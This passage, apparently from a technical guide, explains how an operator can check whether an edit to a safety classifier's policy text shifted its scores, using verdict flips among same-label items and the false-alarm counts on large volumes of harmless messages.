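In step 4, suppose that 17 verdicts changed among 500 items with the same label, 14 from "safe" to "unsafe" and 3 the other way. If the edit were equally likely to change a verdict in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The new text has probably raised the scores, so the threshold may need to rise. An even split would mean that the edit had changed the ranking near the threshold without generally raising or lowering the scores, so moving the threshold wouldn't help.

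Step 5 matters because a labeled test set is usually too small to measure a low false-alarm rate. With 300 harmless items and a 1% rate, an operator expects three false alarms, and a rise to six could easily be chance. In 20,000 harmless messages, the same change would be a rise from 200 to 400. If the policy was only reworded, only messages whose verdicts changed can affect the number of errors, so nobody has to read the rest. If a rule changed, the operator should also search for messages that the new rule covers, because a guard that fails to apply it will give them the same verdict as before.
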